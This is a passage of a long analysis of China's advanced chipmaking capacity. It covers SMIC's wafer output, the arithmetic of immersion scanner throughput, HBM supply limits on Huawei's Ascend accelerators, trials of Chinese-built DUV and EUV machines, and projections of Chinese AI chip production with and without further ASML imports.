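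| 760,000 AI chips from other designers | 5,000 | 14,600 |
| Total | 19,500 | 39,300 |

Known products could use 20,000 to 40,000 wafers a month, which runs from about the top of Nikkei's range to a little below SemiAnalysis's estimate for the end of 2025, so there is no need to assume a large hidden use. The 40,000 figure is probably too high because some designers' chips must be smaller than a 910C, foreign foundries may have made some of them, and part of Huawei's 910C supply used dies from TSMC.

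The table omits several uses of wafers. SMIC also makes wafers to test and improve its processes, which take up machine time but yield few chips for sale. Zhao said a rise in engineering and research wafers would slightly lower SMIC's utilisation in the fourth quarter of 2026. Huawei may also be storing dies. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for about a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei shipped.

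SMIC's accounts suggest lower volumes. Its largest customer spent about $750 million in 2025. If that was Huawei, and SMIC charged an assumed $10,000 per 7 nm wafer, the money would have bought 75,000 wafers, or about 6,300 a month. That would not have been enough for 40 million phone chips, let alone any Ascend dies. Unless Huawei pays through several companies or SMIC charges it less, SMIC made far fewer advanced wafers than SemiAnalysis estimates.

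Part of the capacity may exist only on paper. An estimate based on SMIC's scanner purchases would include lines that still lack other machines.

### How many wafers the scanners could print

Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that the roughly 90 immersion scanners Chinese companies bought in 2024 could sustain "several million" 7 nm-class wafer starts. If the scanners never stopped, each could make a theoretical maximum of 2.4 million passes a year, for a total of 216 million. Dividing that total by the 80-odd lithography steps in a 7 nm chip gives 2.7 million wafers a year, and dividing it by the 34 patterning steps that Tom's Hardware reports gives 6.4 million. Even the lower figure is 225,000 wafers a month, more than four times the highest estimate of SMIC's capacity in 2025.

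Brown and Khan estimate that one NXT:1980i could support production of more than 100,000 Ascend 910C equivalents a year, according to Lianhe Zaobao. At 100,000, those accelerators would contain 200,000 dies, and SMIC would have to make about 267,000 if a quarter of the packages fail. Making 267,000 dies would take about 8,500 wafers at a yield of 39 percent, or 16,700 at 20 percent. The calculation by Fedasiuk and Torres implies 30,000 to 71,000 wafers for each machine, two to eight times as many.

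The two estimates can differ this much because small changes in the inputs multiply. A scanner stops for maintenance, waits for wafers and repeats failed exposures. The table covers one NXT:1980i over a year under three sets of assumptions, each with 75 percent of packages working.

| | Ideal | Middle | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 2.4 million passes achieved | 100 percent | 70 percent | 50 percent |
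| Immersion passes per wafer | 34 | 50 | 60 |
| Wafers a year | 70,600 | 33,600 | 20,000 |
| Yield of 910C dies | 39 percent | 30 percent | 20 percent |
| Finished 910Cs a year | 826,000 | 302,000 | 120,000 |
| Scanners needed for 50,000 wafers a month | 9 | 18 | 30 |
| Scanners needed for 600,000 wafers a month | 102 | 214 | 360 |

Halving the time in use halves the output. Going from 34 passes to 60 cuts output by a further 43 percent, and the lower yield cuts what remains by almost half. Together, these changes reduce the number of accelerators to about a seventh. Brown and Khan may have used different inputs, but their figure of more than 100,000 is close to the cautious case.

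Even on the cautious assumptions, 30 scanners, about a ninth of the roughly 270 NXT:1980i machines that Chinese-owned fabs have imported, could print SMIC's 50,000 wafers a month. Memory makers and 28 nm lines use many of those machines, but the margin is wide enough that a scanner shortage is unlikely to have limited SMIC's advanced output in 2025. This is consistent with the shortage of American etching, deposition and inspection tools that CSIS's sources described.

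If the 2030 target means 600,000 wafers a month in total, meeting it would take 360 scanners in the cautious case, more than the 343 immersion scanners of all models that CTS counts. The middle case would take 214, and China could free up that many only by moving scanners from memory and older logic. A 5 nm-class process needs more passes per wafer, so it would require more scanners in every case.

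### Why finished accelerators depend on memory and packaging

An AI accelerator also needs HBM to feed data to its logic dies quickly enough. A packaging company mounts the memory stacks beside the logic dies on an interposer, a shared base full of fine wiring. A 910C uses eight stacks.

Huawei has relied on foreign HBM. The United States announced controls on its sale to China on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks between those dates, according to SemiAnalysis. SemiAnalysis puts China's total stock at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

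In September 2025 SemiAnalysis expected this shortage to cut Huawei's production sharply. It thought that CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory, would produce only about 2 million stacks of HBM in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that Huawei could not make even a million accelerators that year without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei avoided the shortage by changing the chip, with Ascend 950PRs making up half of its 1.5 million units in 2026. The 950PR probably uses a slower type of memory that CXMT already makes in large numbers. It has half the 910C's memory bandwidth, so Huawei designed it for prefill, the stage in which a model reads the user's input, because that stage depends less on fast memory.

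| Accelerator | Units in 2026, Epoch AI's median | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled foreign HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and the smaller Chinese maker XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

The estimate of 240,000 units with Chinese HBM is uncertain. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets three-quarters of CXMT's HBM and that CXMT increases its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. But in November 2026 Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported that no Chinese manufacturer could yet produce HBM in volume. CXMT's latest type was reportedly in risk production, an early run before a manufacturer has fully qualified its process. Huawei designs its own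 HBM and does not say who makes it.

Packaging failures reduce the number further because each one wastes good parts. If only 75 percent of 910Cs survive packaging, Huawei uses an average of 2.7 working logic dies and 10.7 HBM stacks for each one it can sell. China's 13 million stacks would then be enough for about 1.2 million 910Cs instead of 1.6 million.

Because of these limits, accelerator shipments can be used to estimate the minimum number of wafers SMIC makes, but not the maximum. Zafar calculates that SMIC's reported target of 50,000 wafers a month, at a 20 percent yield, would supply enough dies for 400,000 910Cs a month before packaging losses. Huawei would need 3.2 million HBM stacks a month to finish them, which would use up all 13 million in about four months. With too little memory for its 910Cs and 950DTs, Huawei has less reason to order more large dies from SMIC, which can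 instead use the wafers for phone chips or for accelerators with slower memory.

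## Trials of Chinese-built lithography machines

ASML's scanners print every advanced chip that China makes, according to the August 2026 Tom's Hardware article *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Chinese companies have built immersion scanners that could eventually replace ASML's, and a government project has built an EUV machine. No public evidence shows that a Chinese fab has sold a 7 nm chip printed on any of these machines.

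The table gives the stage each machine had reached by December 2026. A prototype runs in its maker's laboratory, a machine on trial is in a fab where engineers test and adjust it, and a machine in production prints chips for sale.

| Machine | Type | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Yuliangsheng's scanner | Immersion, for 28 nm chips | Trial at SMIC |
| Aishengna's scanner | Immersion, for 28 nm chips | Trial, with a few machines built |
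| SMEE's SSA/800 | Immersion, for 28 nm chips | Announced in 2023, no known trial |
| SMEE's SSA600 | Dry, for 90 nm chips | Production on a small scale |
| Shenzhen machine | EUV | Prototype |
| Langdao Silex's light source | One part of an EUV machine | Prototype |

### The scanner at SMIC

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up part-owned by SiCarrier. Yuliangsheng built the machine for 28 nm chips, and SMIC hoped to make 7 nm ones with it through multipatterning. Early results were promising, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025), but nobody could say when the scanner would be ready for volume production. Even a successful trial would not let China print finer chips than before. As heise online's *7 nanometers* points out,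 the machine would only replace imported ones. (Some articles call this scanner "Mount Everest", but TrendForce gives that as the code name of a separate EUV project.)

Tom's Hardware's *China's largest chipmaker testing first homegrown immersion DUV litho tool* likens the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which dates from 2008. That model has a numerical aperture of 1.35, a resolution of 38 nm and an overlay of 2.5 nm. Tom's Hardware based the comparison on the Financial Times's description, not on measurements.

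The published specifications of the NXT:1950i are also close to those of the NXT:1980i, which Chinese fabs already use for 7 nm chips. But an overlay figure can describe either how well one machine repeats its own work or how well two machines match, which is harder, and Tom's Hardware does not specify which it means for the NXT:1950i. Nobody has published the overlay or speed of Yuliangsheng's scanner. The comparison with the NXT:1950i therefore gives a rough idea of how fine a pattern the scanner can print, but not of whether it can line up the several patterns that a 7 nm layer needs.

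Tom's Hardware suspected that SMIC had only just begun printing test patterns. It expected the scanner to join a 28 nm line in 2027 but not to print chips below 10 nm until at least 2030, after a major redesign. By late 2025 Yuliangsheng had reportedly delivered three machines to fabs, though neither the company nor its customers confirmed this.

### Aishengna's first machines

In July 2026 The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun manufacturing immersion scanners. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and about 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT as its first customers.

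A day later, a single unnamed source told Reuters that the company was Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group (*China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, The Straits Times). According to corporate records cited in the report, two state-owned shareholders founded Aishengna in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of registered capital, and it shares an address with Yuliangsheng. The source said Aishengna had absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and from Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), an older state-backed scanner maker. Aishengna's scanner was therefore probably developed from the one SMIC was already testing.

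In the headlines, "mass production" means building the scanners, not making chips with them. On 30 July DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had delivered its first five machines and that they were being validated in fabs. Tom's Hardware still described the first deliveries as due later in the year. Either way, the machines were on trial, and Reuters' source said they needed more testing and were far from matching ASML's.

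| | Aishengna | ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners in 2026 | About 5 | About 130 |
| Immersion scanners in 2027 | About 20 | About 170, if output rises with planned capacity |
| Wafers per hour | Not published | 330 |
| Overlay | Not published | 2.5 nm |

Tom's Hardware gives the speed and overlay of ASML's "current flagship" immersion scanners without naming a model. The overlay figure matches that of the NXT:1980i, not the more accurate NXT:2100i.

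By the CTS estimate, Chinese-owned fabs imported 89 NXT:1980i scanners in 2025. Twenty Chinese-built machines would be less than a quarter of that number. All 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 would add about 7 percent to the 343 scanners in the CTS count, and some would go to a memory maker.

Even so, a 7 nm line does not need many scanners. If 25 Chinese machines matched the NXT:1980i, they could print about 42,000 wafers a month, cautiously assuming that they complete half the theoretical number of passes and that each wafer needs 60. At half that speed, they could print 21,000, roughly the top of Nikkei's estimate of China's total advanced output in early 2026. Aishengna is more likely to struggle with the quality of its machines than with making enough of them, at least if it meets its 2027 target.

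The target of quadrupling production in a year is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major breakthrough* reports that most of the components are Chinese, but that some critical ones come from Japan and delays at local suppliers held back output in 2026. Those suppliers would have to catch up to meet the target, and Japan could restrict the parts it sells.

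### What a scanner needs around it

No public report identifies the Japanese parts. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* describes lasers and precision optics as the areas where Chinese substitutes are weakest. Three foreign companies, one of them an ASML subsidiary, hold more than 80 percent of the market for the lasers that produce 193 nm light. Beijing RSLaser has a prototype, but it is intended for scanners for 90 nm and 65 nm chips. ASML has relied on one German company, Zeiss, for its projection optics since 1983.

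A scanner also works with a track, the machine that applies and develops the resist. Tokyo Electron had 89 percent of the world market for tracks in 2022. The Chinese track maker Kingsemi has reached 28 nm and is working towards 14 nm.

Resist is another weak point. Four Japanese companies hold 72.5 percent of the market for 193 nm resists, while Chinese suppliers have less than 1 percent of the immersion segment. A resist from Nata Opto-electronic, one of those suppliers, passed its first customer's tests in December 2020, but the company had sold little resist by 2024. Fabs already buy foreign tracks and resists, so these gaps would not stop Aishengna's trials. But with a wholly Chinese scanner, SMIC would still depend on Japan for every wafer it exposed.

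### What SMEE sells

SMEE has been building lithography machines for much longer than Aishengna, but its products are for older types of chips. According to CSIS's 2025 commentary *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, its strongest product line is i-line machines, which use 365 nm light, and even there it has only 4 percent of the world market. Its most advanced product on sale is the SSA600, a dry scanner that uses 193 nm light.

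Tom's Hardware reported that the SSA600 was in mass production by May 2025 but had never achieved sustained commercial sales since SMEE built the first one in 2011. An unnamed industry expert told The Insider, a Russian news site, that the machine was rumoured to work so badly that Chinese chipmakers kept buying from ASML.

A dry scanner cannot help much with the fine layers of a 7 nm chip, even with multipatterning. The SSA600 prints features of about 90 nm. If that is its half-pitch, its pitch is 180 nm, and quadruple patterning would reduce this to 45 nm, still too coarse for the 40 nm pitch of the wires in TSMC's 7 nm chips. In 2024 China's industry ministry set out plans for machines with a resolution of 65 nm and an overlay of 8 nm, according to CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster. Quadruple patterning would give such a machine a pitch of 32.5 nm, fine enough for the wires. But an 8 nm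 overlay error is 40 percent of the gap between the wires, so the cuts and vias would often miss their targets.

In December 2025, SMEE won a government contract worth about $16 million for a scanner that uses 248 nm light, with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm. Such machines can print the coarse upper layers of a chip, but SMIC has plenty of older imported scanners for those layers.

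SMEE also announced an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips, the SSA/800, in 2023. Late that year, one of its shareholders claimed that the company had developed a 28 nm machine, then retracted the claim. No fab is known to have used one. In November 2026 SMEE exhibited new machines and claimed that more than 90 percent of the key components in the chipmaking models were Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). SMEE said these models were moving into volume production. Using more Chinese parts makes a machine less vulnerable to export controls but does not make it print finer patterns.

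### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine. Two people familiar with the project said that a team of former ASML engineers completed it in Shenzhen in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. It fills almost an entire factory floor, whereas ASML's are about the size of a school bus. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes that work on it.

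The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. Tom's Hardware wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet exposed a wafer, a step that comes before making a chip.

In ASML's machines, lasers hit droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn them into plasma at about 200,000 °C, which gives off EUV light. Mirrors then carry the light to the mask and on to the wafer. Even the best EUV mirrors absorb about 30 percent of the light that reaches them, so less than 3 percent would remain after ten reflections. Any flaw in a mirror also distorts the pattern. Reuters' sources said the Chinese prototype lagged mainly because the team had struggled to get optics like those Zeiss makes for ASML.

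The team takes parts from older ASML machines and buys others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon, according to two of Reuters' sources. Using salvaged parts is a reasonable way to build one prototype, but it would be hard to build dozens of machines that way.

The government wants the prototype to make working chips by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Some later articles changed this goal to mass production by 2028, which is much more ambitious. ASML built its first working EUV prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that the first commercial chips came in 2019.

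### EUV work in 2026

No public report in 2026 described a first chip or first exposed wafer from Shenzhen. On 29 September, Richard Yu, head of Huawei's consumer business, told foreign journalists that China was developing EUV equipment but still relied on DUV, according to Lianhe Zaobao. He gave no timetable.

Chinese researchers have published more about light sources. Tom's Hardware reports that a group led by Lin Nan, who used to run ASML's light source technology, converts 3.42 percent of its laser's energy into EUV light. A commercial source needs roughly 5.5 percent. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 W with a different method, while ASML's production sources deliver about 600 W.

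In October 2026 a start-up with roots at Tsinghua University exhibited a smaller EUV source in Shanghai. The company's name appears in English as both Langdao Silex and Landau Flint, and its investors include SMIC Capital, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site. The company claims that the source produces more than 15 W and has run continuously for more than 100 hours. It did not switch the source on at the exhibition, and its staff expected commercial production to take another three to five years.

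The 15 W that Langdao Silex claims for its EUV source is probably a generous figure. The company seems to have measured it at the plasma, according to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, which summarises a Tom's Hardware article. ASML measures power where the collected light enters the rest of the machine, after much of it has been lost. Langdao Silex's other figures support a measurement at the plasma, since a 1,000 W laser with the claimed efficiency of just over 2 percent would produce about 20 W there.

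ASML introduced 250 W sources for commercial production in 2018 and 2019. Even if all 15 W reached the scanner, a wafer that needs one minute of exposure at 250 W would need almost 17 minutes. The 100 hours is only about four days, while a production line has to run for months.

### From a working scanner to a production tool

Reports that a scanner works usually mean that it has printed a pattern, but a fab needs it to print the same pattern, in the same place, on hundreds of thousands of wafers. JP Morgan analysts, quoted by Reuters, wrote that what matters is "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs."

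A fab has to qualify a new scanner before using it in production. Engineers print test patterns, measure line widths and overlay across each wafer, adjust the machine and repeat. They then send some wafers through the rest of the process and compare the yield with that of wafers from a proven scanner. Each full comparison is slow because a 7 nm wafer spends months in the fab. The Financial Times reported that a new DUV machine typically needs at least a year of such adjustments. If the first Aishengna scanners reached fabs in July 2026 and went through the same process, they would be ready in mid-2027 at the earliest, probably for 28 nm chips first.

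A scanner that passes these tests can still stop too often. One that runs 60 percent of the time prints a third fewer wafers than an equally fast one that runs 90 percent of the time. Breakdowns also hold up the other machines on the line. While its first customers wait, Aishengna will have to build up the spare parts, trained engineers and long experience in customers' fabs that ASML already has.

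The new machine also has to match the others in the fab. Each lens distorts the pattern slightly differently, so two scanners can each print consistently and still place the same feature in different spots. Suppose a Chinese scanner repeats its own patterns to within 2 nm, but its lens places features up to 3 nm from where an ASML machine would. If the fab prints one layer on each, the combined error is typically about 3.6 nm, almost a fifth of the gap between the wires of a 7 nm chip.

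A fab can avoid most of this by sending each wafer back to the same scanner for all its critical layers, but the wafers then have to wait whenever that scanner is busy or broken. With five machines spread across three companies, each company would have only one or two. Starting with less demanding layers would be easier, because small mismatches do little harm there. That would free some ASML scanners for 7 nm work, though fabs outside the memory industry already seem to have enough.

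In The Korea Herald's *Why China's EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that EUV also requires a manufacturer to develop suitable masks, resists and pellicles (thin membranes that keep particles off the mask) and to control the hydrogen inside the machine. Ahn thought that China could demonstrate an EUV machine but was unlikely to have one fit for volume production within ten years, and pointed out that Nikon and Canon had never achieved this.

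### How much faith to put in the reports

According to CSIS's commentary, Chinese announcements in this field deserve caution because local governments, universities and companies compete for money and recognition from Beijing by announcing breakthroughs. The commentary also says that rumours of domestic 5 nm machines have circulated for years and proved false. SMEE's retracted claim fits this pattern. The Insider's expert said the company had been promising a 28 nm scanner "in six months" for about ten years.

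The argument applies less well to the two most important reports. Reuters learned of the Shenzhen machine from people inside a secret project whose workers used false names, and Aishengna has no website. Neither was seeking publicity, although unnamed sources can still exaggerate. The commentary also appeared before both reports, so its judgement that EUV was "firmly out of reach" did not account for the prototype.

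Using sales data, CSET analysts Jacob Feldgoise and Hanna Dohmen found that SMEE remained far behind ASML and Nikon, and concluded that lithography "remains the critical chokepoint." Sales figures do not show how trials are going, but in early 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of several other Chinese chip companies jointly called the country's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak", Tom's Hardware reported.

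Some observers expect faster progress. Sanne van der Lugt, a researcher affiliated with the Leiden Asia Center in the Netherlands, argued in Sterling's *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that export controls had created a business case for Chinese scanners. A chipmaker would normally reject a slower machine that raised the cost of every chip, but may accept one if it expects to lose access to ASML. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that a Chinese EUV machine was "just a question of timeline", because China can copy a technology that already works.

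Forecasts for immersion scanners differ by several years. In September 2026 UBS analysts expected Chinese machines to reach high-volume manufacturing between 2028 and 2031, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. The AI Futures Project had forecast a commercially viable scanner for 7 nm chips between 2032 and 2038, with a median of 2035. The gap is partly due to different standards, since a machine could be good enough for 28 nm chips, or for a customer with no alternative, years before it was commercially viable at 7 nm. The AI Futures forecast also came out in June, a month before the first reports of Aishengna's machines.

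The two agree more closely on EUV. UBS does not expect a viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade. It thinks China's lithography programme is roughly where ASML's was in 2004, 15 years before the first commercial chips made with EUV.

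## Forecasts of output with and without further tool imports

Forecasts of Chinese chip production have to consider both how fine a pattern a fab can print, which limits how good each chip can be, and how many scanners it has, which limits its output. Press reports often merge the two. Buying another hundred NXT:1980i scanners would raise China's output without making its chips more advanced.

### Why shrinking costs so much more after 5 nm

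Printing the parallel lines on a chip is not the main obstacle. An immersion scanner can print lines at a pitch of about 76 nm, which quadruple patterning reduces to 19 nm. The tightest wires in TSMC's 5 nm process have a pitch of 28 nm, so a fab could go well past 5 nm before it needed another round of spacers.

The cuts and vias are harder to print, because a scanner can't place two of them closer together than about 76 nm in one exposure. The table gives the fewest masks needed to keep them far enough apart, first for a single row of vias and then for a square grid with a via at every crossing. The last column compares the NXT:1980i's usual 2.5 nm alignment error with the gap between wires.

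| Wire pitch | Masks for one row | Masks for a full grid | Alignment error as share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm (TSMC's 7 nm node) | 2 | 4 | 13 percent |
| 28 nm (TSMC's 5 nm node) | 3 | About 8 | 18 percent |
| 23 nm (a possible next step) | 4 | About 12 | 22 percent |

No real chip has a via at every crossing, so actual mask counts are lower. From the top row of the grid to the bottom, the pitch falls by less than half while the number of masks triples, which is why cost rises so steeply. Each extra mask adds an exposure, an etch and another chance of misalignment. At 7 nm, Tom's Hardware counts up to 34 patterning steps with DUV and nine with EUV. A standard EUV machine can print a pitch of about 26 nm in one exposure, so its advantage over DUV grows at 5 nm.

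Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. Industry insiders told The Economist, in a December 2026 article republished by the Hindustan Times, that about 40 percent of advanced chips made with older scanners work, compared with the usual 80 percent. If a wafer costs 45 percent more and half as many of its chips work, each working chip costs 2.9 times as much. At a 20 percent yield, it would cost 5.8 times as much. These multiples are rough, since neither source gives the size of the chips.

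David Dai, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, told The Economist that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. SMIC's latest process, N+3, gives this some support, because one of its wiring layers is already at the limit of double patterning and any tighter version would need quadruple patterning there too. But SemiAnalysis considers each change needed to match TSMC's 5 nm density plausible, and TechInsights thinks multipatterning could reach 3 nm. N+3 is therefore not a physical limit, and Dai's claim is more convincing as a judgement about cost and yield. The Chinese government may still pay for chips too expensive for any commercial buyer.

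A teardown could prove Dai wrong, but by December 2026 no laboratory had reported a Chinese chip close to the density of TSMC's 5 nm process.

These forecasts assume that China has no working EUV machine in a fab. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was reportedly worried that EUV technology had reached China. ASML denied shipping any EUV system there, or any components designed for one. *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) notes that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need extensive help to install and calibrate, which makes a secret delivery hard to imagine.

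Chinese companies can also improve their products without finer patterns. Huawei stacks dies in its phones and links AI accelerators into very large clusters, including one with 15,488 chips connected by optical cables (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A large cluster makes up for weak chips by using more of them, which takes more wafers and electricity. Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't make enough for Chinese customers.

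### The distance from TSMC, Samsung and Intel

TSMC began making 7 nm chips in 2018 and 5 nm chips in 2020, and it now makes 2 nm chips, according to the AI Futures Project. SMIC sold its first 7 nm chips in 2022, four years after TSMC began making them. By late 2026, SMIC still had not matched the transistor density TSMC reached in 2020, so it trails by at least six years at that level.

Samsung also has a 2 nm process, and Intel makes laptop chips on 18A, a process of roughly the same generation. Both have begun using High-NA EUV machines, which have a numerical aperture of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for standard EUV machines. At the k1 factor needed to print a 28 nm pitch on a standard machine, a High-NA machine could print a pitch of about 17 nm in one exposure, which is finer than an immersion scanner can print even with quadruple patterning.

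Tom's Hardware describes High-NA machines as entering early production at Intel and Samsung, but TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* reports that Intel already uses High-NA in volume manufacturing and that TSMC is working on it. Each High-NA exposure covers only half the usual area, which makes very large chips such as AI accelerators harder to print.

ASML also plans better standard EUV machines. According to Tom's Hardware, its roadmap includes one for the 1.4 nm generation in 2030 or 2031 and another for the 1 nm generation and beyond in 2032 or 2033, with alignment errors of 0.7 nm or less. The best scanners SMIC is known to have show errors of 1.3 nm or more. If SMIC reached true 5 nm density in 2028, it would be eight years behind TSMC, and SMIC's rivals would be preparing their third generation after 5 nm.

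### The Center for Technology & Statecraft's projection

Analysts compare national stocks of AI chips in "H100 equivalents", after an Nvidia accelerator released in 2022. In October 2026 Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk put China's stock at around 1 million and the US stock at upwards of 30 million, but warned that all such estimates were hazy. Chinese companies could also use almost a million more remotely, in data centres in Thailand, Malaysia and other parts of South-East Asia. China is further behind in production, which Fedasiuk and Torres put at 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the American-led chip industry, including Taiwan and South Korea.

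Nicholas Brown and Saif Khan of the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS) estimated how far China could close this gap if scanners were its only constraint, and Brown explained the reasoning to ChinaTalk. They calculated how many AI chips the estimated 343 immersion scanners in Chinese-owned fabs could print, and compared the result with US production through 2035. They assumed that China learns to make all the etching, deposition and other tools it now imports, and that every scanner goes to advanced fabs that make only AI chips.

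Brown said that, even under these generous assumptions, China would make about a tenth as many AI chips as the United States. If Chinese fabs instead kept importing about 90 scanners a year, as they did in 2024 and 2025, China could approach or even reach parity within ten years, provided that US growth also tapered off, Chinese growth accelerated and China gave priority to AI chips.

Zakaria asked whether this was a 1 percent possibility or something policymakers should seriously worry about. Brown replied that the size of the American lead matters more than whether China overtakes the United States, since nothing changes at the moment China makes one more chip than the United States does. On this view, a tenfold lead is worth much more than a small one, and a ban could be worthwhile even if parity is unlikely.

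### Which assumptions matter most

Imports alone would not be enough to reach the projected near parity with US output. About 300 of the scanners in the CTS count are NXT:1980i machines or better. Importing 90 a year for ten more years would bring the total to 1,200, four times as many. If the present fleet could match a tenth of US output, 1,200 scanners would match about 40 percent. The remaining factor of two and a half would have to come from better yields, faster scanners or slower American growth.

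Better yields could provide much of the increase in output. If SMIC's yield rose as Goldman Sachs expects, each wafer would give more than three times as many working chips in 2035 as in 2026. How much this would change the CTS result depends on the starting yield Brown and Khan assumed.

Growth in American production matters just as much. If each scanner can support 100,000 Ascend 910C equivalents a year, as Brown and Khan estimate, the 300 scanners China already has could support about 30 million. If that were a tenth of US production in 2035, the United States would be making about 300 million. A 910C has roughly 80 percent of an H100's raw computing power, so US production would equal about 240 million H100s a year, eight times the total the United States had in October 2026. Such growth is possible, because AI chips are improving quickly and companies are spending heavily on them. But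 if American output reached only a third of that, China's existing scanners could support almost 30 percent of it.

The assumption about other tools makes both projections too high for the next few years. In early 2025, SMIC's 7 nm line had spare scanners but too few American etching, deposition and inspection machines. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese makers of etching and deposition tools now sell more than KLA, but KLA is mainly an inspection company, so the comparison is weak evidence that the Chinese tools are good enough for 7 nm. Chinese companies also had almost no share of the atomic layer deposition market in 2024. Until Chinese toolmakers improve, an extra scanner may add nothing to China's output of advanced chips, and a ban on scanners alone would have little effect on that output.

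Chinese fabs will not use every scanner for AI chips either. The table shows how many 7 nm-class wafers China could make each month in 2035 if it used a quarter or all of its scanners for them. The low figures are based on 20,000 wafers per scanner a year and the high figures on 33,600, which are the cautious and middle cases from the earlier estimate of one NXT:1980i's output. All the figures assume that the other tools are available and that no scanner wears out.

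| Scanner imports for ten years | Scanners in 2035 | Wafers a month, a quarter of scanners | Wafers a month, all scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 125,000 to 210,000 | 500,000 to 840,000 |
| 45 a year | 750 | 313,000 to 525,000 | 1.25 million to 2.1 million |
| 90 a year | 1,200 | 500,000 to 840,000 | 2 million to 3.4 million |

Even with no further imports, a quarter of China's existing scanners could print the 100,000 advanced wafers a month that it reportedly wants within a year or two. To print the 410,000 a month that Goldman expects in 2035, China would have to move scanners from memory and 28 nm chips, import more or build its own. A ban on scanner sales would therefore affect output much more in the 2030s than in 2027.

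Imports may fall below 90 a year even without a ban. ASML's sales to China dropped sharply in the first half of 2026, although its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects new Chinese fabs to support demand in 2027 and beyond. According to the Tom's Hardware report on the CTS study, used NXT:1980Di scanners are readily available, so Chinese fabs might replace some lost imports unless the controls also stopped second-hand sales.

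China could also replace imported scanners with its own. Brown is confident that it will not make good enough scanners in sufficient numbers until sometime in the 2030s. The AI Futures Project reached a similar view from ASML's history. It judged Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner to be about as advanced as ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took eight more years to build the NXT:1980Di, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production three years after that. At the same pace from 2025, China would build a comparable scanner in 2033 and begin commercial 7 nm production with its own scanners in 2036.

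That method relies on a single company, ASML, whose circumstances differ from China's. Chinese engineers know which approaches worked, can take ASML machines apart and have recruited former ASML staff. AI tools that write software and simulate experiments could also speed them up, and the AI Futures Project considers the size of that effect a large source of uncertainty. However, China's suppliers are less experienced, and its fabs have shown little interest in inferior machines. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV tools by 2030, several years earlier than these estimates.

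A 2019 forecast has held up so far. Khan, now a CTS author, wrote in CSET's *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage* that China would very likely fail to build a competitive lithography industry within a decade. In 2026 Chinese immersion scanners were still in trials.

If Chinese companies built 20 scanners a year from 2027 to 2035, and each ran at half the speed of an ASML machine, they would add the equivalent of 90 ASML machines. That would raise the existing fleet's capacity by less than a third. Only much faster growth in Chinese scanner production would overturn the CTS result.

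### How long scanners would run without ASML

The CTS projection treats a scanner imported in 2018 as still working in 2035. That is reasonable if ASML keeps repairing it. Fedasiuk and Torres warn that such servicing could keep the fleet running indefinitely, while CNAS expects a significant decline within a year without it.

Nobody has published data on how fast immersion scanners fail without their maker's help, so we can only calculate the effect of assumed failure rates. If a fifth of the remaining scanners stopped working each year, about 150 of the 300 better ones would be left after three years. If half stopped each year, 75 would be left after two.

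China could protect its most valuable production for some time. Making 100,000 advanced wafers a month would take 60 scanners, at 20,000 wafers a year each. The fleet would shrink to 60 in about seven years at the slower rate and a little over two at the faster one, and fabs could extend either period by stripping broken machines for parts. Fabs would probably use their best scanners for AI and phone chips, so production of ordinary chips would fall first.

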